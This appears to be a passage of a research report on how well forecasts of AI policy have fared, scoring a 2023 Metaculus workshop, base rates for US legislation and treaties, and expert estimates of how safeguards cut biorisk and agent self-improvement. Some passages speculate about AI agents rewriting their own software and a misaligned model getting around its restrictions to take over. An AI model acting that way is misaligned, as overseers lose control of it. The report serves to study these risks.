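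The directive against Anthropic had a clearer effect on what people thought worth forecasting. Someone opened the Manifold market on whether the government would do "something like this" again, and it reached 52%. In Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, five traders gave 40% to a similar order against either of those two companies before 2027. Before June the idea had seemed remote. On Metaculus' *Will the US restrict access outside the US to some APIs* (2023), 93 forecasters in October 2025 gave a 1.9% chance that the US would restrict foreign access to generative AI through programming interfaces by the end of that year. The directive came less than six months after that deadline, so it doesn't prove them wrong, but it does suggest that a low forecast for one year shouldn't be read as a sign that a government would never act.

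Late in June, the administration also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model. Metaculus lists this as a reason for higher odds of a binding rule, but it could just as easily lower them, because officials have less need to issue an order if companies comply with requests. The experts who expected a late restriction had made a similar argument. The 50% forecast could therefore stay unresolved for years while the government regularly influences releases.

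In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. None of the dated forecasts above clearly comes after the letter, so they can't show whether the letter or Amodei's outline changed forecasters' minds.

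The letter doesn't seem to have produced quick legislation. In September there were three Senate proposals: a "kill switch" bill from John Kennedy, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. Senators told Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that none of them was moving. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance to act before the midterm elections as essentially gone, and Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found little agreement among lawmakers on what to do. A statute before the end of 2026 now looks very unlikely, but support from the head of a leading AI company could easily matter more to forecasts for 2027 or 2028 than it did to those for the last weeks of 2026.

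### What counts as binding

A rule can bind a company without giving the government much control over its models. Under California's SB 53 and New York's similar law, companies write their own safety frameworks, and neither state approves models before release. The EU AI Act goes further. Since August 2026, Article 93 has allowed the European Commission to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine the company if it refuses. Some LEAP experts thought the first restriction would come from this power.

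China already requires registration and testing of models, as part of what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations. The first ones dealt mainly with controlling online information, and more recent safeguards cover AI agents. If success only requires binding rules in one of the two leading AI countries, governance arguably succeeded years ago.

The US government has acted forcefully with very little written law. In October 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Companies have to take officials' views into account before releasing their strongest models, although Congress has never passed a licensing law. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* argues that a full licensing system normally needs legislation and shouldn't come from the executive alone.

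Executive action is also easy to reverse. The Commerce Department restored Anthropic's two models on 1 July, less than three weeks after the directive. In an earlier case, described in RAND's question, the Biden administration issued export controls in January 2025 on the weights (the numerical values that make a trained model work) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before it was due to take full effect. A question that counted rules once they were published would have counted this as a binding rule on frontier AI, even though it never restrained anyone.

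Two Manifold markets on national restrictions of advanced AI differ in what they count. One asks whether a country will ban advanced AI and explicitly excludes licensing and risk-based rules. The other, *Will any country officially ban or heavily restrict the use of advanced AI systems*, counts licensing if it is severe enough, and ten traders put the chance at 32% in May 2026. The US system might meet the second market's criteria but could not meet the first's.

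The answer to whether governance has succeeded therefore ranges from "yes" to "probably not for decades":

| Definition of success | Position in December 2026 | Nearest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A legally binding rule covers some frontier developers | Met in the EU, China and California | None needed |
| A Western government can restrict access to a frontier model | Met in June, for under three weeks | 50% by 2030, for initial releases only |
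| The US has a new federal safety requirement, by law or executive order | Not met | 21% for 2026 |
| The US and China are party to a treaty on AI development | Not met | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| Major powers enforce a moratorium | Not met | 23% by 2034, from nine traders |

These definitions can't be neatly ranked from weakest to strongest, because a law that meets one can remove rules that meet another. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. State of AI notes that Congress could settle the dispute with a federal statute that expressly overrides the state laws. If that statute contained one modest safety requirement, the forecasts for federal legislation would resolve as "yes", while SB 53 and New York's law might be overridden. A federal law could also narrow the powers that the government used in June. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s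 *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026), which cites Politico, Anthropic circulated a draft in October that would let the government block a model only if it risked more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Who or what brought a rule about also matters to someone deciding whether to fund governance work. One Manifold market is meant to capture this. It is on whether the AI safety community will successfully advocate for a significant global slowdown by the end of 2027. The slowdown has to be connected to safety concerns and meet at least two of three conditions: an agreement among leading countries, voluntary slowdowns at leading companies, or substantial regulatory barriers in leading countries. The other questions count a rule whether or not advocates contributed to it. Someone could have predicted the June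 directive correctly while believing that policy research had no effect on it.

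## How reliable are forecasts of AI policy?

How far to trust a 16% or 50% forecast depends on how accurate similar forecasts have been, but few forecasts about AI laws and treaties have reached their deadlines. The best early set comes from a two-day workshop that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran in spring 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out. Around 20 forecasters, AI researchers and policy specialists took part, but each question got only five or six answers on average. Metaculus published the median answers and described them as having "low to moderate resilience", so a little new evidence could have shifted them.

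### What happened to the 2023 forecasts

| What had to happen | By | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies have to report large training runs | 2026 | 15% | Arguable |
| The US limits the computing power used in training | 2027 | 15% | No |
| The US stops language models from calling their own programming interfaces | 2027 | 7% | No |
| The US does that and also outlaws open release of powerful models | 2027 | 5% | No |
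| Three of the largest AI labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment | 2027 | 50% | Arguable |
| The US president publicly opposes AI racing | 2025 | 8.5% | No |
| Both main candidates discuss AI meaningfully in a 2024 presidential debate | 2024 | 40% | No |
| The US enforces chip firmware that tracks usage | 2028 | 7% | Open |
| The US and China sign a treaty on transparency about large training runs | 2030 | 16% | Open |

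Whether the reporting forecast came true depends on how one reads it. On 30 October 2023, about six months after the workshop, President Biden signed an executive order that made companies tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. If the forecast meant that a requirement would exist at some point before 2026, it came true, and 15% looks much too low. If it meant that a US requirement would be in force when 2026 began, it did not come true.

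The published forecast doesn't name a country either. The workshop focused on US policy, but since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required companies to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A question about any government would therefore have resolved yes on both readings.

The forecasts about computing power and programming interfaces are easier to score. No US law or order caps the computing power used in training, and with under four weeks left, it is safe to count that as a no. The idea of restricting programming interfaces came from worries about Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, early programs that ran a language model in a loop so it could pursue a task by itself. Workshop participants feared such agents would improve their own software. Agents are now ordinary commercial products, and the US has not stopped them from calling the models they run on.

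The workshop's participants used "export controls" on AI models to mean a law against anyone in the US releasing a sufficiently powerful model as open source. The June directive against Anthropic did impose export controls, but on one company's closed models. Fortune (2026) describes the directive as part of a policy with few rules and little transparency. None of the workshop's published forecasts covered such an order.

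### Did the labs make a joint commitment?

In May 2024, at the time of an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. Mantic's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement*, a copy of a Manifold market, lists those four companies as the frontier labs of April 2023, with Google DeepMind in place of Google.

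There is a good case for counting this pledge as the joint statement that the workshop gave a 50% chance, because more than three of the largest labs signed it and it covers both development and deployment. But each company sets its own thresholds, so the pledge restricts a company only once that company decides its own model is too dangerous.

Metaculus also had a public question on almost the same event, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), with a deadline at the end of 2025. Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* shows that it resolved no, so the Seoul pledge didn't count towards it. That doesn't quite settle the workshop's version, because the public question was about constraining an AI's capabilities, and a company can delay a model's release without making the model less capable.

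The 2026 statements don't fit the workshop's question any better. Employees, not companies, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and it doesn't call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In late July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders increasingly agreed a slowdown might be needed, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws were still urging the labs to work together to pace development, so they evidently didn't consider the Seoul pledge sufficient.

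Even if the Seoul commitments count, companies may not keep them. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute concluded in July that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments.

### Scoring the workshop

The usual measure of accuracy for forecasts like these is the Brier score. It takes the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, squares it, and averages the result over all the questions:

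> Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25. The workshop has two separate policy forecasts with clear results, the ones on computing power and programming interfaces:

> [(0.15 − 0)² + (0.07 − 0)²] ÷ 2 = (0.0225 + 0.0049) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.014

(The 5% forecast adds nothing independent, because it could only come true if the 7% one did.)

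A score of 0.014 looks excellent, but anyone who had dismissed both policies as impossible would have scored a perfect 0. The arguable questions change the picture completely:

| Questions included | Score if the reporting forecast resolves no | Score if it resolves yes |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and programming interfaces | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Those two and reporting | 0.017 | 0.25 |
| Those three and the joint statement | 0.075 | 0.25 |

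Depending on how one question is read, the workshop did either very well or no better than someone who answered 50% to everything. The forecast on the joint statement doesn't settle which, because a 50% forecast adds 0.25 to the score whichever way the question resolves.

Biden's order also doesn't show that 15% was a bad forecast. If the forecasts for reporting, computing power and programming interfaces were all exactly right, and the events were independent, there would still be a 33% chance of at least one happening (1 − 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.93). Reliably telling forecasters whose 15% is accurate from forecasters who should have said 30% would take roughly 50 independent questions. That many are hard to find in AI policy, because one election or scandal can decide a dozen questions at once.

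### Other tests

Forecasts closer to their deadlines have done better, though they were much easier to make. The public joint-statement question stood at 10% in June 2025, with 58 forecasters, and fell to 0.5% by November. In June 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) gave a 2.5% chance that one of those labs would announce a safety pause on all its large training runs by the end of the year. None did. These forecasts had Brier scores of 0.01 or lower, mostly because forecasters recognised that little was likely to change within a few months.

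Some of the most important recent decisions would have been hard to predict. California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models liable if they failed to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. The state legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. A forecaster who expected another veto because of the first would have been wrong, as would one who expected the liability rules to return. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and that the law gave up safety and liability provisions.

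Attempts to override state AI laws were just as erratic. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Five months later Trump issued an executive order against the same laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by more than a year, although the Act was already law. A forecaster could easily have been right about whether the EU would pass an AI law but wrong about when companies would have to obey it.

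### Do forecasters underestimate policy as they did AI?

Forecasts of AI progress have a clearer record. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and only AI company leaders overestimated it, though slightly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

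Epoch AI, however, found that most median forecasts for several 2025 benchmarks were fairly close to the actual scores. Respondents expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, and it scored 40.7%. Their largest error was a 20-percentage-point underestimate on a cybersecurity benchmark.

The workshop's participants were also too cautious in forecasting technology. They gave only a 45% chance that the open-source community would produce a model equal to GPT-4 by 2027, and such models existed by 2024.

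Their errors about policy go in both directions. Biden's reporting rule came sooner than they probably expected, but the 40% chance they gave to a serious exchange about AI in the presidential debates was too high. Metaculus forecasts are similarly mixed. Forecasters there were slow to take restrictions on foreign access to US models seriously, but they were at first more hopeful about a US–China treaty than they were by autumn 2025. The two events that came early were actions by a president's administration, while agreements between several parties have mostly been slow. Forecasters could plausibly be underestimating the chances of administrative action and overestimating those of agreements, but a handful of cases can't establish that.

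Policy forecasts may err differently from forecasts of AI capabilities, because governments can reverse course while capabilities rarely go backwards. Someone who predicts a breakthrough too late is wrong only about its timing, but someone who predicts a rule too late can also overestimate how long it will last. Biden's reporting rule, for example, lasted less than 15 months. Todd also found that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. Legislation may be more like these economic effects than like AI benchmarks, since it too depends on large institutions changing what they do.

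Underestimating AI progress can still distort a policy forecast indirectly, because faster progress may cause accidents sooner. Workshop participants gave a 30% chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 10% otherwise. They set a fairly low bar for such a catastrophe, counting any disaster that led a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. With these figures, a forecaster who thought a catastrophe had a 20% chance would put the overall chance of limits at 14% (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10%). Raising the chance of catastrophe to 60% would increase that only to 22%.

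Participants repeatedly raised the idea that a "warning shot" would make strict policies possible. In their September letter, the state lawmakers used the same phrase to describe the behaviour of AI models in 2026. The US still has no limits on computing power, but Congress has had only a few months to act.

### How often attempts to change US policy succeed

A forecaster can start from a base rate, the share of similar past efforts that succeeded, instead of expert judgment. The best one for US policy is from Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They thought earlier work on lobbying relied too much on famous disputes, and wanted a random sample of the issues lobbyists work on. They drew organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, with more active organisations more likely to be selected, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the most recent federal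 issue they had worked on.

This gave them 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to social workers' pay for treating patients in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
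| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Most attempts failed, but of the 40 issues on which policy changed, 27 had a significant change. Baumgartner and colleagues found that on some issues, especially heated partisan ones, officials could choose only between a large change and none. A forecaster who assumes that Congress will begin with something small on AI could therefore be wrong.

The White House's position was among the best predictors. Significant change came within four years on 8 of the 12 issues where the administration pushed for it, and on 3 of the 18 where it defended existing policy. The difference may be partly because presidents choose fights they expect to win. Money mattered less. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that moving advocates of change from a weak financial position to a strong one, relative to their opponents, raised their chance of at least a modest change within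 two years from 17% to 32%. The effect was not significant after four years. They think this is because well-funded campaigns tend to attract well-funded opponents.

Some change occurred on 41% of the issues, but that figure overstates how often a particular group gets what it wants. On 22 of the issues, advocates of different changes were working against each other, so a change could be a defeat for some of them. However, four years may be too short a period to measure how often policy changes. Lobbyists had been working on 62 of the issues before the study began and carried on after its first two years. The Progressive Policy Institute suggests that a longer study might have found change on more than half of the issues.

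### What treaties have achieved

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review in PNAS of the effects of treaties, which took ten years to complete. Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only about 82 of those studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to a co-author's interview with Nautilus.

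In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on security, human rights, humanitarian crises, the environment and the sea had no measurable benefit overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was even associated with increases in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they don't comply.

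Outside trade and finance, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference. A published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, had set out the plan to compare policy areas and enforcement mechanisms, so the researchers are less likely to have found these patterns by trying comparisons until one showed an effect.

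The result is discouraging for the treaty in the workshop's 16% forecast, which would only require the US and China to be transparent about large training runs. A treaty with inspections and penalties seems more likely to work, but governments will probably find it much harder to agree on.

The review can't provide a base rate for adoption, though, because it starts with treaties that governments had already negotiated. It examines whether states then comply and whether compliance helps. Even on those questions, it doesn't give a percentage that someone could use in a calculation, because it puts all the results on a statistical scale that shows how clearly an effect differs from zero. It also covers only treaties between more than two countries, which excludes the nuclear arms treaties between the US and the Soviet Union and would exclude a pact between just the US and China.

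### Which past cases to compare with

Those nuclear treaties are an obvious source for a base rate. The two superpowers signed major bilateral agreements limiting nuclear weapons or tests in 1972, 1974, 1976, 1979, 1987 and 1991. That is 6 of the 23 years from 1969, when their talks on strategic weapons began, to 1991. If each of the next four years had the same chance, the probability of at least one agreement would be 70%. But starting in 1969 leaves out the years when the superpowers weren't negotiating. Counting from 1949, when both had nuclear weapons, gives 6 years out of 43 and a probability of 45%.

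The US and China have a much worse record, having signed no bilateral treaty limiting either side's weapons since they established diplomatic relations in 1979. Laplace's rule of succession, a common rule for estimating the chance of events that haven't happened yet, gives the chance of at least one in the next m years, after n years without any, as m ÷ (n + m + 1). After 47 years without a treaty, the chance of one in the next four years is 4 ÷ 52, or about 8%.

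| Event to forecast | Past cases | Record | Chance over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal AI policy | All lobbying issues, any change | 40 of 98 | 41% |
| Same | All lobbying issues, significant change | 27 of 98 | 28% |
| Same | Significant change, White House in favour | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Same | Significant change, White House against | 3 of 18 | 17% |
| US–China AI treaty signed | US–Soviet agreements, 1969–1991 | 6 of 23 years | 70% |
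| Same | US–Soviet agreements, 1949–1991 | 6 of 43 years | 45% |
| Same | US–China arms treaties since 1979 | 0 of 47 years | 8% |

For federal policy, the choice of base rate depends largely on what the White House wants, and the current administration's position is hard to classify. It has challenged state AI laws and made its own testing framework voluntary, which suggests using the 17%. But it has also restricted individual models more aggressively than any previous government. It might well support a law that confirmed its own powers and oppose one that created an independent regulator, so the two bills would need different base rates.

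The US–China record covers the right countries for forecasting a treaty, but mostly in years when neither government was seriously trying to limit the other's weapons. The superpower record shows what rivals can do once they are trying, but the superpowers could count missiles by satellite, which isn't possible with training runs. Weighting the 8% and the 45% equally gives 26%, which happens to match Metaculus' autumn 2025 forecast for signing by 2030. Giving the US–China record three times as much weight lowers the estimate to 17%.

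## How much do experts say particular policies would reduce the risk?

A rule's conditional effect is how much it would lower the risk if it passed, which is a separate question from whether it will pass. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends building forecast questions around such effects, so that decision-makers can see what difference an action would make. Two exercises have produced such estimates for particular policies, one on self-improving AI agents and one on epidemics. Larger surveys either measure how much experts favour a policy or group all policies together.

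### Self-improving agents

At the 2023 workshop that produced the adoption forecasts above, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute also tried to estimate what some of the policies would achieve. They began with four scenarios for 2030, ranging from a lasting pause in AI development to human extinction. Experts listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and the organisers matched roughly the top twenty with possible US policies and agreements between labs. Small teams of participants then answered questions based on those matches.

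One question was about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI agent rewrites the software around its language model, uses the better version to improve that software again, and so on. The teams gave paired forecasts, estimating how often the outcome would happen across all the futures in which the government adopts a policy and across all those in which it doesn't.

| Policy | Chance of self-improvement without it | With it | Difference |
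|---|---|---|---|
| The US stops language models from calling their own programming interfaces | 90% | 67% | 23 points |
| The US does that and also outlaws open release of powerful models | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

It is tempting to conclude that the limits on interfaces remove 23 points of risk and the ban on open release removes another 7. The workshop's own adoption forecasts imply something quite different. Participants gave the interface limits a 7% chance and both policies together a 5% chance, so in five out of seven futures with interface limits, the US also bans open release. If the chance of self-improvement is 60% in those five, it has to be 84.5% in the other two for the average to come out at 67%:

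> (5 × 60% + 2 × 84.5%) ÷ 7 = 67%

On these figures, interface limits alone would lower the chance of self-improvement by only 5 or 6 points, and adding the ban would lower it by about 24 more. That is plausible, because anyone can run an open model on their own computers, where a rule about programming interfaces is hard to enforce. So few people answered each question that the medians may not be exactly consistent, so 84.5% isn't anyone's considered view. But the 23 points clearly can't all come from the interface limits.

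Self-improvement is also a very different outcome from an AI takeover. Participants in the same workshop gave only a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2030, so they evidently expected most self-improving agents not to cause a catastrophe by then. Cutting the chance of self-improvement by 30 percentage points would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 points, assuming that every such catastrophe came through self-improvement and that both chances fell by the same proportion.

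A policy can also have side effects that a single pair of forecasts doesn't measure. Participants gave a 51% chance that more than ten developers would be at the frontier in 2030 without limits on computing power, and a 68% chance with them, partly because the limits would stop the top labs from pulling ahead. More competitors could intensify the race. The group that looked at this still thought the benefit of slower progress would outweigh that harm, but Metaculus published no figure for the benefit.

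### Why the difference is not the policy's effect

The interface limits looked more effective than they were because they tended to be adopted alongside another policy. This problem, which statisticians call confounding, arises whenever futures with a policy differ in other ways from futures without it.

Workshop participants thought US limits on computing power were three times as likely after a moderate AI catastrophe. Futures with limits are therefore more likely to include such a catastrophe, and AI may well be more dangerous in those futures.

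An example shows how much this could matter. It uses the workshop's figures of a 30% chance of limits after a moderate catastrophe and 10% otherwise, but the other numbers are invented. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such a catastrophe. Suppose also that without limits, the risk of a later takeover is 20% if the catastrophe has happened and 5% if it hasn't, and that limits cut the risk by a quarter in either case.

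| Futures considered | Share with an earlier catastrophe | Takeover risk |
|---|---|---|
| Those in which the US adopts limits | 75% | 12.2% |
| Those in which it doesn't | 44% | 11.6% |
| All futures, if none had limits | 50% | 12.5% |
| All futures, if every one had limits | 50% | 9.4% |

The limits lower the risk of a takeover by about 3 points. But a forecaster who answered the paired question perfectly would give the top two figures, 12.2% and 11.6%, and a reader would conclude from them that the limits make a takeover slightly more likely.

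Confounding can also make a policy look more effective than it is. A US government that stopped models from calling their own interfaces would probably be unusually worried about AI, and companies and voters in that future might be more cautious too. Some of the 23 points would then come from that caution rather than from the law. Participants thought this policy very unlikely, so they were imagining unusual futures, and nobody recorded what else they assumed about them.

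Later events can't settle the matter, because only one forecast in each pair can be checked. The US has not adopted the interface limits, so nobody will find out whether 67% was a good forecast. A better question would first specify how dangerous AI has become, then introduce the policy.

### Safeguards against AI-enabled epidemics

For the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk from large language models (LLMs), *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

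The participants first estimated a baseline risk, then considered thirteen scenarios in which AI had become more capable. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. In another, it had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. For the influenza scenario, they also estimated the risk with two sets of measures in place. One required companies to keep frontier models closed and protect them against jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The other legally required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA in major economies to screen customers and orders.

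| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| Same, with both sets of measures | 0.4% |

The 0.4% figure is for the influenza scenario, so the right comparison is with 1.25%, not 1.5%. The measures lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, nearly nine-tenths of the increase from AI.

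This is one of the best-designed estimates for any AI policy. It has a countable outcome, a fixed year and an explicit baseline, and the same people gave figures both with and without the measures. Most importantly, AI is equally capable in both cases, so the measures can't appear ineffective merely because governments adopt them when AI becomes dangerous. Some confounding could remain, since an expert might assume that a screening law would pass only after an attempted attack.

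The estimate can be used directly in the formula for the governance chain. If a campaign raised the chance that the whole package is put in place by 10 percentage points, in a world that matched the influenza scenario, the risk for that year would fall by 0.085 percentage points, or 8.5 basis points. A governance funder couldn't take credit for the whole reduction, because protection against jailbreaking is partly technical work. The study also doesn't include a budget, so a funder can't use it to work out what those 10 points would cost.

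The forecasts for the capability scenarios are also confounded. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, so to forecast the risk if it did so by early 2026, they had to imagine AI advancing surprisingly fast. They may have raised their forecasts because of that speed as much as because of the test result. So although the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the virologists by April 2025, it doesn't follow that the risk is now 1.5%.

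*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the danger separately, using historical cases, expert judgment and rates from comparable events. It concludes that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make viruses as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks. The increase amounts to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Like the expert study, it finds an increase of just under one percentage point, but for a narrower group of attackers. Its estimate depends just as heavily on how much AI helps a novice.

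### A laboratory test of the forecasters

The nonprofit Active Site measured that help directly. It gave 153 novices laboratory materials and eight weeks to complete tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with predictions from 77 forecasters.

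| | Completed all three core tasks, internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models made no statistically significant difference, although the median forecaster had expected success to more than double. Virologists made the largest errors, which is a concern for a study that relies mainly on biologists. In a follow-up survey, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

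This also affects the estimate for the safeguards, because restrictions on AI models can't remove more risk than the models add. Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which language models raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. The median forecast of an outbreak in that case was 0.7%, up from 0.3%, so perfect restrictions on the models would prevent at most about 0.4 percentage points of risk.

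The trial shows that well-qualified people can be badly wrong about one step in the argument for a policy, and that an experiment can correct them. It doesn't show that the safeguards are unnecessary, because the models it used are now more than a year old, and the forecasters' estimate that 7% of novices would succeed with 2026 models could easily prove too low.

### Why the biological figures don't carry over to AI takeover

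AI takeover is too different from the risk that AI adds in biology to assume that policy would reduce both by the same proportion. Even if safeguards remove nearly nine-tenths of the added risk in biology, it doesn't follow that a good set of laws would reduce Carlsmith's 5% for takeover to about 0.5%.

Screening works because many attackers would have to order genetic material from a company, and a government can make the company check the order. AI takeover has no obvious equivalent. The closest is computer chips, which a treaty could track, but a misaligned model might be running on chips whose owner had followed every rule. Protection against jailbreaking is also meant to stop dangerous users, but in a takeover the danger comes from the model, which might be able to get around its restrictions by itself.

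The evidence also differs. Biologists can draw on past outbreaks, laboratory accidents and attacks, and can test whether novices can carry out particular steps. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so although researchers can test models for sabotage or deception, they would still have to guess how often such behaviour would lead to a permanent loss of control.

### Surveys that rank policies

Surveys of AI governance cover many more policies, but less precisely. For its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the think tank Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance aimed at protecting humanity's long-term future, and received 107 responses in October and November 2022. The survey asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk"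 but broader than a single project.

Respondents also described their overall plan for managing advanced AI, said when they expected it to arrive, and estimated the total risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. That estimate was their only answer expressed as an amount of risk. A respondent who put the risk at 30% and strongly supported one of the goals might have thought that achieving the goal would lower the risk to 29%, or to 10%.

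The funding question is still closer to a donor's decision than the workshop's paired forecasts are. A sensible respondent would consider whether a goal was achievable, how much it would help and whether others were already paying for it. The answer combines these judgments into a single feeling, so nobody can separate them afterward. Rethink Priorities shares the results only on request, and a member of its team later warned that the survey came before ChatGPT and so might have odd omissions.

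In a later survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts more directly whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Loss of control was not one of the four. Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information got the most agreement, from 70% to 91% depending on the risk. Thresholds set by a third party that, if crossed, would immediately halt development or deployment got between 51% and 78%.

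Agreement of this kind doesn't show how large an effect the experts expect. Nine in ten could agree that incident reporting helps while each thinks it would remove 1% of the risk, and the experts who favour the thresholds could think that thresholds would halve the risk.

The list is unusual in including both governance measures and technical methods, such as training models to avoid unsafe behaviour, making them resist attacks and removing harmful knowledge from them. None of these three methods was among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues prioritised. Those eight were mostly about outside scrutiny and company governance, such as independent audits and whistleblower protection. The most technical of them was filtering a model's inputs and outputs.

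That result is limited evidence that governance would succeed. The survey assumed that the hardest parts of governance would be achieved: the law would require every measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would oversee it. Only 8% of the experts worked in industry, and the lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

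The 2026 expert panel described earlier did give probabilities, but only for an unspecified package of "pragmatic mitigations". Its figures for other risks are weak evidence of whether the experts had policy in mind. With the package, the estimated chance of a catastrophe fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks (a drop of about 43%) and from 17% to 7% for competition between AI developers or states (about 60%). The drop for misalignment was a little under half.

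The larger fall for competition might mean that experts think rules are especially good at restraining a race. However, different experts rated different risks, and Saeri and colleagues say their design can't show whether experts think a risk is easier to reduce or whether a high risk just has further to fall. They didn't ask which measures would work, and they suggest having a separate panel rate measures on effectiveness and tractability.

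### What each study measured

None of the studies estimated how much extra work would raise the chance of adoption.

| Study | Effect of extra work on adoption | Compliance | Fall in risk with the policy in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus workshop, 2023 | Blank; gave only the chance of adoption | Not separated | 23 or 30 points, for self-improving agents |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Blank | Not separated | 0.85 points for one year, for a major epidemic |
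| Rethink Priorities, 2022 responses | Blank; respondents may have considered it | Blank | Blank; measured support for funding |
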